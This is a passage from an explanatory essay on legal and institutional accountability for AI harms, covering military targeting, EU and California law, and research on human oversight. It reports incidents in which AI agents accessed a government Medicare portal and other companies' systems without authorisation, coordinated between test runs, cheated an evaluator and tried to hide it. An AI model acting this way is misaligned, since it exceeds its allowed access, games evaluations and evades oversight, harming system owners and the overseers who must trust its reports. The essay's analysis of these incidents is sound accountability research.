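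Officials disagree about AI's role in the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven, an AI system, to identify top-priority targets. The Pentagon's unpublished investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Other press accounts citing US officials also blame ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. But former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, although Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according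 to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the use of AI in the strike had not violated the company's "red lines" (News Times, *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, 2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, June 2026).

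The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it had not released them by 26 November. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026).

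Albergotti's sources, Petraeus and Amodei could all be right. The software may have worked as designed using a record that people had failed to update, a person may have approved the result, and Anthropic may have been unable to see how the military used its model. None of this explains why no one acted on the warnings. The Pentagon is best placed to explain that, because it controlled the pace of the strikes, the rules for checking intelligence and the number of staff working to protect civilians. So far, it has also controlled whether anyone outside can read its investigation.

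If the inquiry blames only the officer who approved the target, that officer could become a moral crumple zone. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, although many people may have worked in parallel and prepared some targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence.

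Such a disaster can happen without AI. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 passengers, and investigators blamed errors by its overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience false assumptions often caused civilian deaths, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He was more concerned about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides.

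### Negotiating over control and accountability

Grote and colleagues propose that developers, users and their managers negotiate who will control what and who will answer for it. The negotiations should begin when the parties define the problem the AI system is meant to solve, and continue for as long as anyone uses it, because both the system and its uses will change. For example, a developer might agree to make its software easier to understand. It would give up some secrecy, but users would make fewer mistakes and the developer would face fewer claims for damages.

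In one of their examples, a company was building an AI hiring tool. Its data scientists needed assessments of employees' performance, which managers and staff were reluctant to provide. The human resources team told staff about the expected benefits and told the datascientists about the legal and ethical limits, then set a common standard for assessments across the company. In another case, researchers and a public health agency developed a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool. After long consultation, they chose a much simpler model that everyone involved could understand, though it was slightly less accurate.

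Negotiation might have helped the sub-postmasters too. Before agreeing to cover losses, they could have demanded full records of their transactions and a way to dispute a shortfall. But the Post Office had little reason to offer this to people who each ran a single branch. It changed course only after 555 of them sued it together. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often get their way, citing Uber's refusal to disclose the algorithms that match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers' performance. They hope that a shared norm of accountability will lead such companies to give up some control. Judging by the Horizon case, courts may have to compel them.

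The people a system affects may also be left out of the negotiations. Grote and colleagues concentrate on those closest to the development and use of AI, and consider the interests of others, such as rejected job applicants, only indirectly. The Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic could agree on exactly who controls and answers for each part of Maven without consulting anyone who might live near a target. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. An outside forum, such as a legislature or a court, can require protections that neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to request.

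### Captains and ministers

Some people seem to be rightly held accountable for things they do not control. In June 2017 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The navy removed the captain from command even though he had been asleep in his cabin, and few people think being asleep should free a captain from accountability.

The captain's case fits the theory better than it first appears. He could not steer the ship while asleep, but he had authority over how the crew were trained, who kept watch and when they had to wake him. Grote and colleagues similarly expect senior managers to answer for how their organisation works, even if they never work with the software directly. A captain also accepts the role knowing what it involves.

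Ministers often have less control than captains, since they may oversee thousands of officials whom they did not choose. In 1954 a British minister resigned over his officials' mishandling of some farmland at Crichel Down. The home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, then told Parliament that a minister need not defend wrongdoing that he disapproved of and had not known about, but must still account to Parliament for what had gone wrong. This separates blame from the duty to explain, which requires much less control. A minister can find out what happened, report it and change the department's rules.

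It therefore seems fair to hold people accountable for events beyond their immediate control if they knowingly took on the role, can investigate and change how the work is done, and face consequences that suit their part in the harm. Losing a command or a ministerial post may be suitable even for someone who did nothing shameful, but prison is not. The sub-postmasters had agreed to run their branches, but they could neither investigate Horizon nor change it, and some went to prison.

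Holding people at the top accountable can also go wrong, because a resignation may satisfy the public before anyone has explained what happened, leaving the same problems for the next minister. The hospital's chief executive could fairly be held accountable for the man who waited four hours, because she can question the developer, change the contract and put more nurses on the night shift. But her resignation alone would not help the next patient with an unusual heart condition.

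## Who answers for harm by an AI system under present law?

The law treats an AI system as a thing, so the duties connected with it fall on people and organisations. Some of these duties apply before anything goes wrong. For example, a developer may have to test its system, and a regulator can fine the developer for failing to do so even if nobody is harmed. After harm occurs, liability rules determine who must compensate the victim. Criminal law also applies after the event, but to punish offenders, and serious offences usually require proof of what the offender intended or knew.

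The man with the heart condition could try to claim compensation for negligence. He would have to show that the hospital or the developer owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness. For example, someone who keeps a tiger usually has to pay if it mauls a neighbour, however strong the cage was.

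Product liability applies to the makers of defective products. In the European Union (EU) this liability is strict, so the man would have to prove that the ranking software was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the developer had been careless. American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which makes the test closer to negligence. Strict liability can close one of the responsibility gaps because it determines who pays even when nobody is to blame.

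### What developers and deployers must do in the EU

The EU's AI Act places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for ranking emergency patients. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, examines two of its articles on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The developer can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

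- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

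Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The article comes close to requiring institutional control, but it does not mention independence or time. A hospital could train its night nurse, authorise her to change the list and still leave her ten seconds for each name. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether she had the "necessary support".

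Lawyers disagree about whether Article 14 binds deployers as well as developers. Some say it binds only developers, since it concerns how they design and supply a system. Constantino argues that it should bind both, because tools for oversight are useless without people whose job is to use them. He reads it together with Article 26. On that reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Article 26 gives deployers oversight duties either way.

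Responsibility is hard to assign in practice when one party fails. If the developer supplied ranking software with no way to override it, Constantino thinks the hospital could plausibly deny responsibility for the missing oversight. The developer might reply that the hospital should never have used such software on a ward. Constantino expects some blame-shifting, partly because the Act does not define "effective" oversight.

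The Act also makes deployers partly answerable to the people their systems affect. Under Article 86, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in that decision. The man could use this right to question the hospital, which could no longer simply refer him to the developer.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

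General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have separate rules. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

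### Who pays for harm in the EU

A fine goes to the authorities, and the AI Act gives the victim no right to compensation. To claim it, the man would need another law, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. The directive applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

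A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is close to the opposite of the defence Matthias gave his lift manufacturer, who blamed the lift's own learning.

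Proving a defect in a complex AI system could still be very hard, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, once the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. In the Horizon cases, the courts instead presumed that the computer system was working properly, which put the sub-postmasters at a disadvantage.

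Liability also depends on who controls the product after it is sold. A manufacturer usually escapes liability for a defect that arose only after the product went on sale, unless the defect lies in software or updates that the manufacturer still controls. A hospital that substantially altered its ranking software outside the developer's control could itself count as the manufacturer. Both rules fit Grote and colleagues' advice to match accountability with control.

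Under a defence that matters for AI, manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although a member state can remove this defence. The directive covers only some harms, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system could not claim under it, nor could a company that lost business.

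In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those cases. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims still depend on the law of each member state, so the same complaint about the same software could have different results in France and Poland.

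### One defence that California rules out

California has taken a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

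AB 316 therefore does not create strict liability. A patient who sued the ranking software's developer in California would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The developer could not argue that the software decided by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the error. Both arguments can rest on the same facts, and courts have had little time to decide how to distinguish them.

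In ImmuniWeb's *OpenAI breach puts every AI agent deployer on notice*, the security specialist Ilia Kolochenko says that AI agents "almost certainly will" go rogue during security tests if safeguards are insufficient. If he is right, this could help victims, because developers that run such tests will find it hard to call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

Companies have already tried the argument that AB 316 forbids. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about refunds, and in 2024 the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay under ordinary negligence law, so AB 316 may mainly state a rule that many judges would have applied anyway.

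Under a similar rule that Utah passed in 2024, a company cannot excuse a consumer protection violation by saying that generative AI committed it. In 2025 two U.S. senators proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app after her son's suicide. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

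### An existing regulator steps in

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is using much older powers to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

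The FTC's general power covers unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, as when a company promises safeguards it does not have. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on whether anyone intended an AI agent's actions.

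This makes the FTC a forum in Bovens's sense, since it can compel companies to answer. But for a first offence under this general power, it usually orders the company to change its conduct, with fines if the company disobeys. A law about consumers also doesn't easily cover an attack on a foreign government's computers, unless the company had misled its own customers about the risk.

### The Medicare breach

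An incident in Australia shows how much these rules leave unsettled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

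The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

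The email came 83 days after the breach. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented what happened, and 29 passed afterwards. A law requiring developers to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the email forward by only two weeks. To shorten the first 54 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely.

#### What Australian law required

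Australia makes it a crime to gain unauthorised access to restricted data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", but does not admit that anyone at OpenAI intended this. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of a person or company. Hattie thinks this will be very difficult when an agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

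Under Australian law, courts can sometimes attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, but they normally look first for an employee, agent or officer who carried out the act. An "AI agent" is probably not an agent in that sense, since the law was written with people and companies in mind.

In a civil claim for negligence, the government would not have to prove intent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting its computers from the internet. A court might well find that a reasonable developer would have done so or monitored the agent better. But the government would also have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to find one when the only loss is financial. Here the loss may have been little more than the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

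OpenAI's legal duty to disclose the breach is equally doubtful. Australia's main law on data breaches requires an organisation to report the loss of personal information that it holds. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, not OpenAI, and would not have applied if the agent saw no personal information. Such laws were written on the assumption that the intruder is a criminal who will not contact the victim. It is new for the intruder to be an AI developer that discovers the breach in its own records and can report it.

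Services Australia had duties too. Official advice in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* reminds government bodies that they must keep their own systems secure. A portal that let any visitor run instructions on its server was a serious weakness that a human criminal could have used. This does not excuse OpenAI, but the public can reasonably ask both organisations for an explanation.

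Australian law has already held the deployer of an automated system responsible. From 2016 the government used a system called Robodebt to compare welfare payments with people's annual income, and left recipients to prove they had not been overpaid. Constantino recounts that the Federal Court ruled Robodebt unlawful in 2019 and the government had to return the money. The case was easier in one respect, because the government itself had sent the demands for repayment and nobody had to ask whose intentions lay behind them.

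#### What happened to OpenAI

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, initially promised a strong response, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* on the day the government made the breach public. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By 10 November the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

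OpenAI therefore explained itself to a forum but has so far faced no formal penalty. Bovens might still call this accountability, since bad publicity and the threat of new laws are a kind of consequence. Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an official review of the breach. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but these did not themselves create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations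 on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. By November, ministers were planning new legislation for 2027 and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under the plan, companies would have to allow independent checks of their models and quickly report incidents to the government.

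The most important proposal for criminal law is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would largely avoid Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor could focus on the company's precautions. Australia already has such an offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. For AI, "reasonable steps" would be hard to define, because even the developers do not know which precautions are enough.

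The review also suggested protecting companies that report incidents and near misses promptly. Existing Australian rules limit how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber attack. Extending this protection to AI developers would probably bring more reports, but might make those reports harder to use against the companies that wrote them. A government that wants both early warnings and penalties would have to decide which matters more in a given case.

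#### The same breach under other laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach would qualify, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or the serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

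The Act also exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agent was part of an internal exercise but acted on a real government's server, so each side could claim the wording supports it. The question may soon arise in practice. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed break-outs by their agents.

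California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not cover this breach. AB 316 would matter only if the Australian government brought a civil claim governed by Californian law.

| | Australia | European Union | California |
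|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have to report the breach? | No clear duty, but the government plans one | Perhaps, to the Commission | Probably not |
| Could it say that the AI acted on its own? | Yes, and this makes intent harder to prove | Yes, but this would not by itself excuse a defective product | Not as a defence to a civil claim |
| What is the main obstacle to holding it liable? | Proving intent in a criminal case, or a duty of care in a civil one | The research exemption, and a product liability law that only individuals can use | Proving carelessness and a loss that the law recognises |

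None of the three clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the organisation that most needed the information. The European and Californian duties are owed to public authorities, which would then have to pass on the warning, perhaps to another country.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Some lawyers would deal with these difficulties by making AI systems legal persons. A legal person can own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. It does not need a mind or a body. Companies, which have neither, have been legal persons for centuries. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up.

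The practical case for personhood is that it would give victims a single defendant. The law firm BTO notes in *When AI goes rogue* that one incident may involve a model, an agent built on it, a cloud service, outside platforms and a customer's own code, each perhaps from a different organisation. A victim may need years to find out which of them was at fault. If the agent had its own money or insurance, the victim could claim from the agent and leave the companies to argue among themselves. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason, arguing that AI systems with rights to hold property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so more reason to cooperate with people.

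The main objection to making AI systems legal persons is that it would shield the people behind them. Suppose a company sets up an AI agent as a legal person with $10,000, and the agent does $5 million of damage. If the victims can sue only the agent, they recover 0.2% of their losses, and the company has little reason to be careful. *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, makes a similar argument, warning that people could use such artificial persons to avoid liability.

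After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts raised the same concern about language. They warned that attributing too much to AI could give companies a loophole, GovTech reports. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, pointed out that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a human gives it an objective. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) said that "the AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind it.

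Supporters of legal personhood for AI could answer that the law might require each agent to carry enough insurance and also let victims sue the company. But legislators could require the same insurance of developers and deployers without creating a new kind of legal person. Many countries already require insurance for cars, and the insurers pay victims without the car being a defendant. Some American states have already ruled out AI personhood, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

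A proposal between these positions would give AI agents legal duties without legal rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could treat agents as actors that can break it, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal actions. Courts could then find that the agent in the Medicare portal had broken the rules on computer access, and ask what OpenAI had done to prevent it. The agent would own no property and pay no damages, so the company could not shift liability to it.

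## Do human overseers catch and correct errors?

Many laws and company policies address the risk of AI errors by assigning a person to watch the system and overrule it when it is wrong. This gives the person control only if they notice the errors and can act in time. Experiments show that people often miss a machine's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. In a few workplaces, though, overseers have noticeably improved a system's decisions.

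### What an overseer needs

The engineer John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a system only if they have the necessary skill, enough time to understand what the system is about to do, and knowledge of its limits and the circumstances it is working in. Some of this knowledge must come from outside the system. A judge who receives a recommended prison sentence from a computer can compare it with case law and the evidence heard in court, but a nurse who sees only a ranked list has nothing to compare it with and may simply click "OK".

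Skill fades without practice. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, it had weakened the skill the doctors would need to notice its mistakes.

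An overseer also needs information about the case and the authority to change the outcome, which the night nurse in the hospital might lack. Even an overseer who has all of this may not step in. McDermid points to evidence that people struggle to keep concentrating on an automated system and may be unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. People also make the opposite error of rejecting good advice. One form of this is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm that outperforms them, often because they have seen it make a mistake.

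Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested the first error in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with chatbot suggestions that the doctors could choose to consult. Half the doctors received only sound suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

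Part of that gap may reflect good advice helping the first group, because no group worked without the chatbot. But all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and this result suggests that awareness alone will not protect them from it.

American bail judges often overrule an algorithm when they would do better to follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a court where an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial and the judge can overrule it. They compared the judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved alone, based on whether released defendants went on to commit misconduct. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and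 most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to a striking detail.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, which makes it hard to oversee a fairly accurate system. Suppose the hospital's software ranks 200 patients in a night and gets four of them wrong. A vigilant nurse catches three of the four, but also wrongly changes 5% of the 196 correct rankings, or about ten patients. That leaves about eleven errors instead of four. Telling her to be more suspicious might lead her to catch the last error but also to change ten more correct rankings. She can improve on the software only if she gets better at telling its correct rankings from its wrong ones, and for that she needs information besides the list.

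### Making overseers answer for their checking

One obvious remedy is to make overseers answer for the result. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effect of accountability depends on its form. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already decided when they learn they must explain themselves tend to defend the decision.

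Accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know about it before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they do not know;
- wants an accurate answer;
- cares about how they reached it more than how it turned out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

However, effort can correct only some kinds of mistake. Grote and colleagues cite the review for the finding that people must understand a bias before accountability can reduce it.

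The hospital could easily make the nurse accountable in the wrong way. If her manager judges her on how closely the ward follows the software, she knows that agreeing with it is the safe answer, and she has a reason not to overrule it. The arrangement would be much closer to what Lerner and Tetlock describe if an experienced colleague, who hadn't hinted at the right answers, asked her the next morning how she had checked ten rankings.

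In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that they could have noticed from other instruments. Pilots who were told they would have to explain their performance did no better than the rest. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

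In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the same team then gave 181 students a simpler flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this benefit. Students in a laboratory are a poor guide to professionals with years of habits, and the pilots' results suggest that telling professionals they are accountable may not change those habits.

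### A case in which oversight helped

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 a computer has given them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the workers which ones.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did. The workers were less likely to follow the computer when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

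In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later examined four years of decisions in the same office. If the office had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20%. The workers reduced it to 9%. Their effect on accuracy was less clear.

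These workers had several advantages over the doctors and most of the judges. They had heard the caller's account, which the algorithm did not have, and they could look up the family's records themselves. They had been doing this work before the tool arrived, and the county presented the score as one consideration among several. The workers also told the researchers that they knew some of the algorithm's limitations and adjusted for them.

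### Green's argument against relying on overseers

Ben Green (2021), a scholar of technology policy, thinks cases like Allegheny are too rare to support the laws that depend on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He identifies two flaws that these policies share.

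People mostly cannot do what human oversight policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better when the advice comes with an explanation. Working conditions can make this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

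The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending, partly because they would remain free to disagree with it. That freedom does little for the defendant if judges can't tell when such a formula is wrong. Green argues that it helps the developer and the agency, because each can blame the person who made the final decision. Elish calls a front-line worker who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone".

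Green therefore wants to put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then have to publish this justification and win approval through a democratic process. Under this rule, a hospital that wanted to rely on its night nurse would have to test whether nurses catch the software's errors during a normal shift. If they did not, the hospital could change their working conditions or give up the software, but it could no longer cite the nurse as a safeguard.

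Some lawyers and philosophers reply that Green asks too little of overseers or judges them by too narrow a standard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes nine roles a person can have in an automated process, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person may also keep the service running when the machine breaks down, slow it down on purpose, or give someone who has lost a benefit a human being to talk to. An overseer who catches few errors could therefore still be worth having. Crootof and colleagues still agree with Green that lawmakers should stop adding a human without saying what the human is for.

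Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful that overseers can correct errors. They argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. Green could accept all four conditions, but he argues that agencies should have to prove they hold before the system affects anyone.

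If applied strictly, his proposal could preserve a human process that is worse than the algorithm it keeps out, because many decisions officials already make would fail the test he sets for algorithms. The proposal also applies to governments, whose plans voters and legislatures can approve, while a private company that tests AI agents on its own computers has no equivalent public to persuade.

### When the system acts faster than anyone can read

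The doctors, judges and call workers considered one decision at a time and could think before anything happened. AI agents take many actions in a row, and an overseer usually sees them afterwards, if at all. An adult reads about 250 words a minute, so if a company ran 100 agents that each wrote 1,000 words of reasoning a minute, it would need 400 people just to read it all. Companies therefore use automated monitors to choose what people see, which makes human oversight depend on how staff respond to alerts.

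The incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026 shows how human oversight can fail. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first brief about the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI wanted to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and then tried to cover this up. No human directed the individual steps.

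The agents spent most of their effort trying to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for answers elsewhere and left each other notes on an internal service, which OpenAI calls a message board.

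Some of the agents had doubts. One reasoned that it should not attack a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, though no person was involved in the approval.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this long before they understood it. The table lists what they did, based mostly on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

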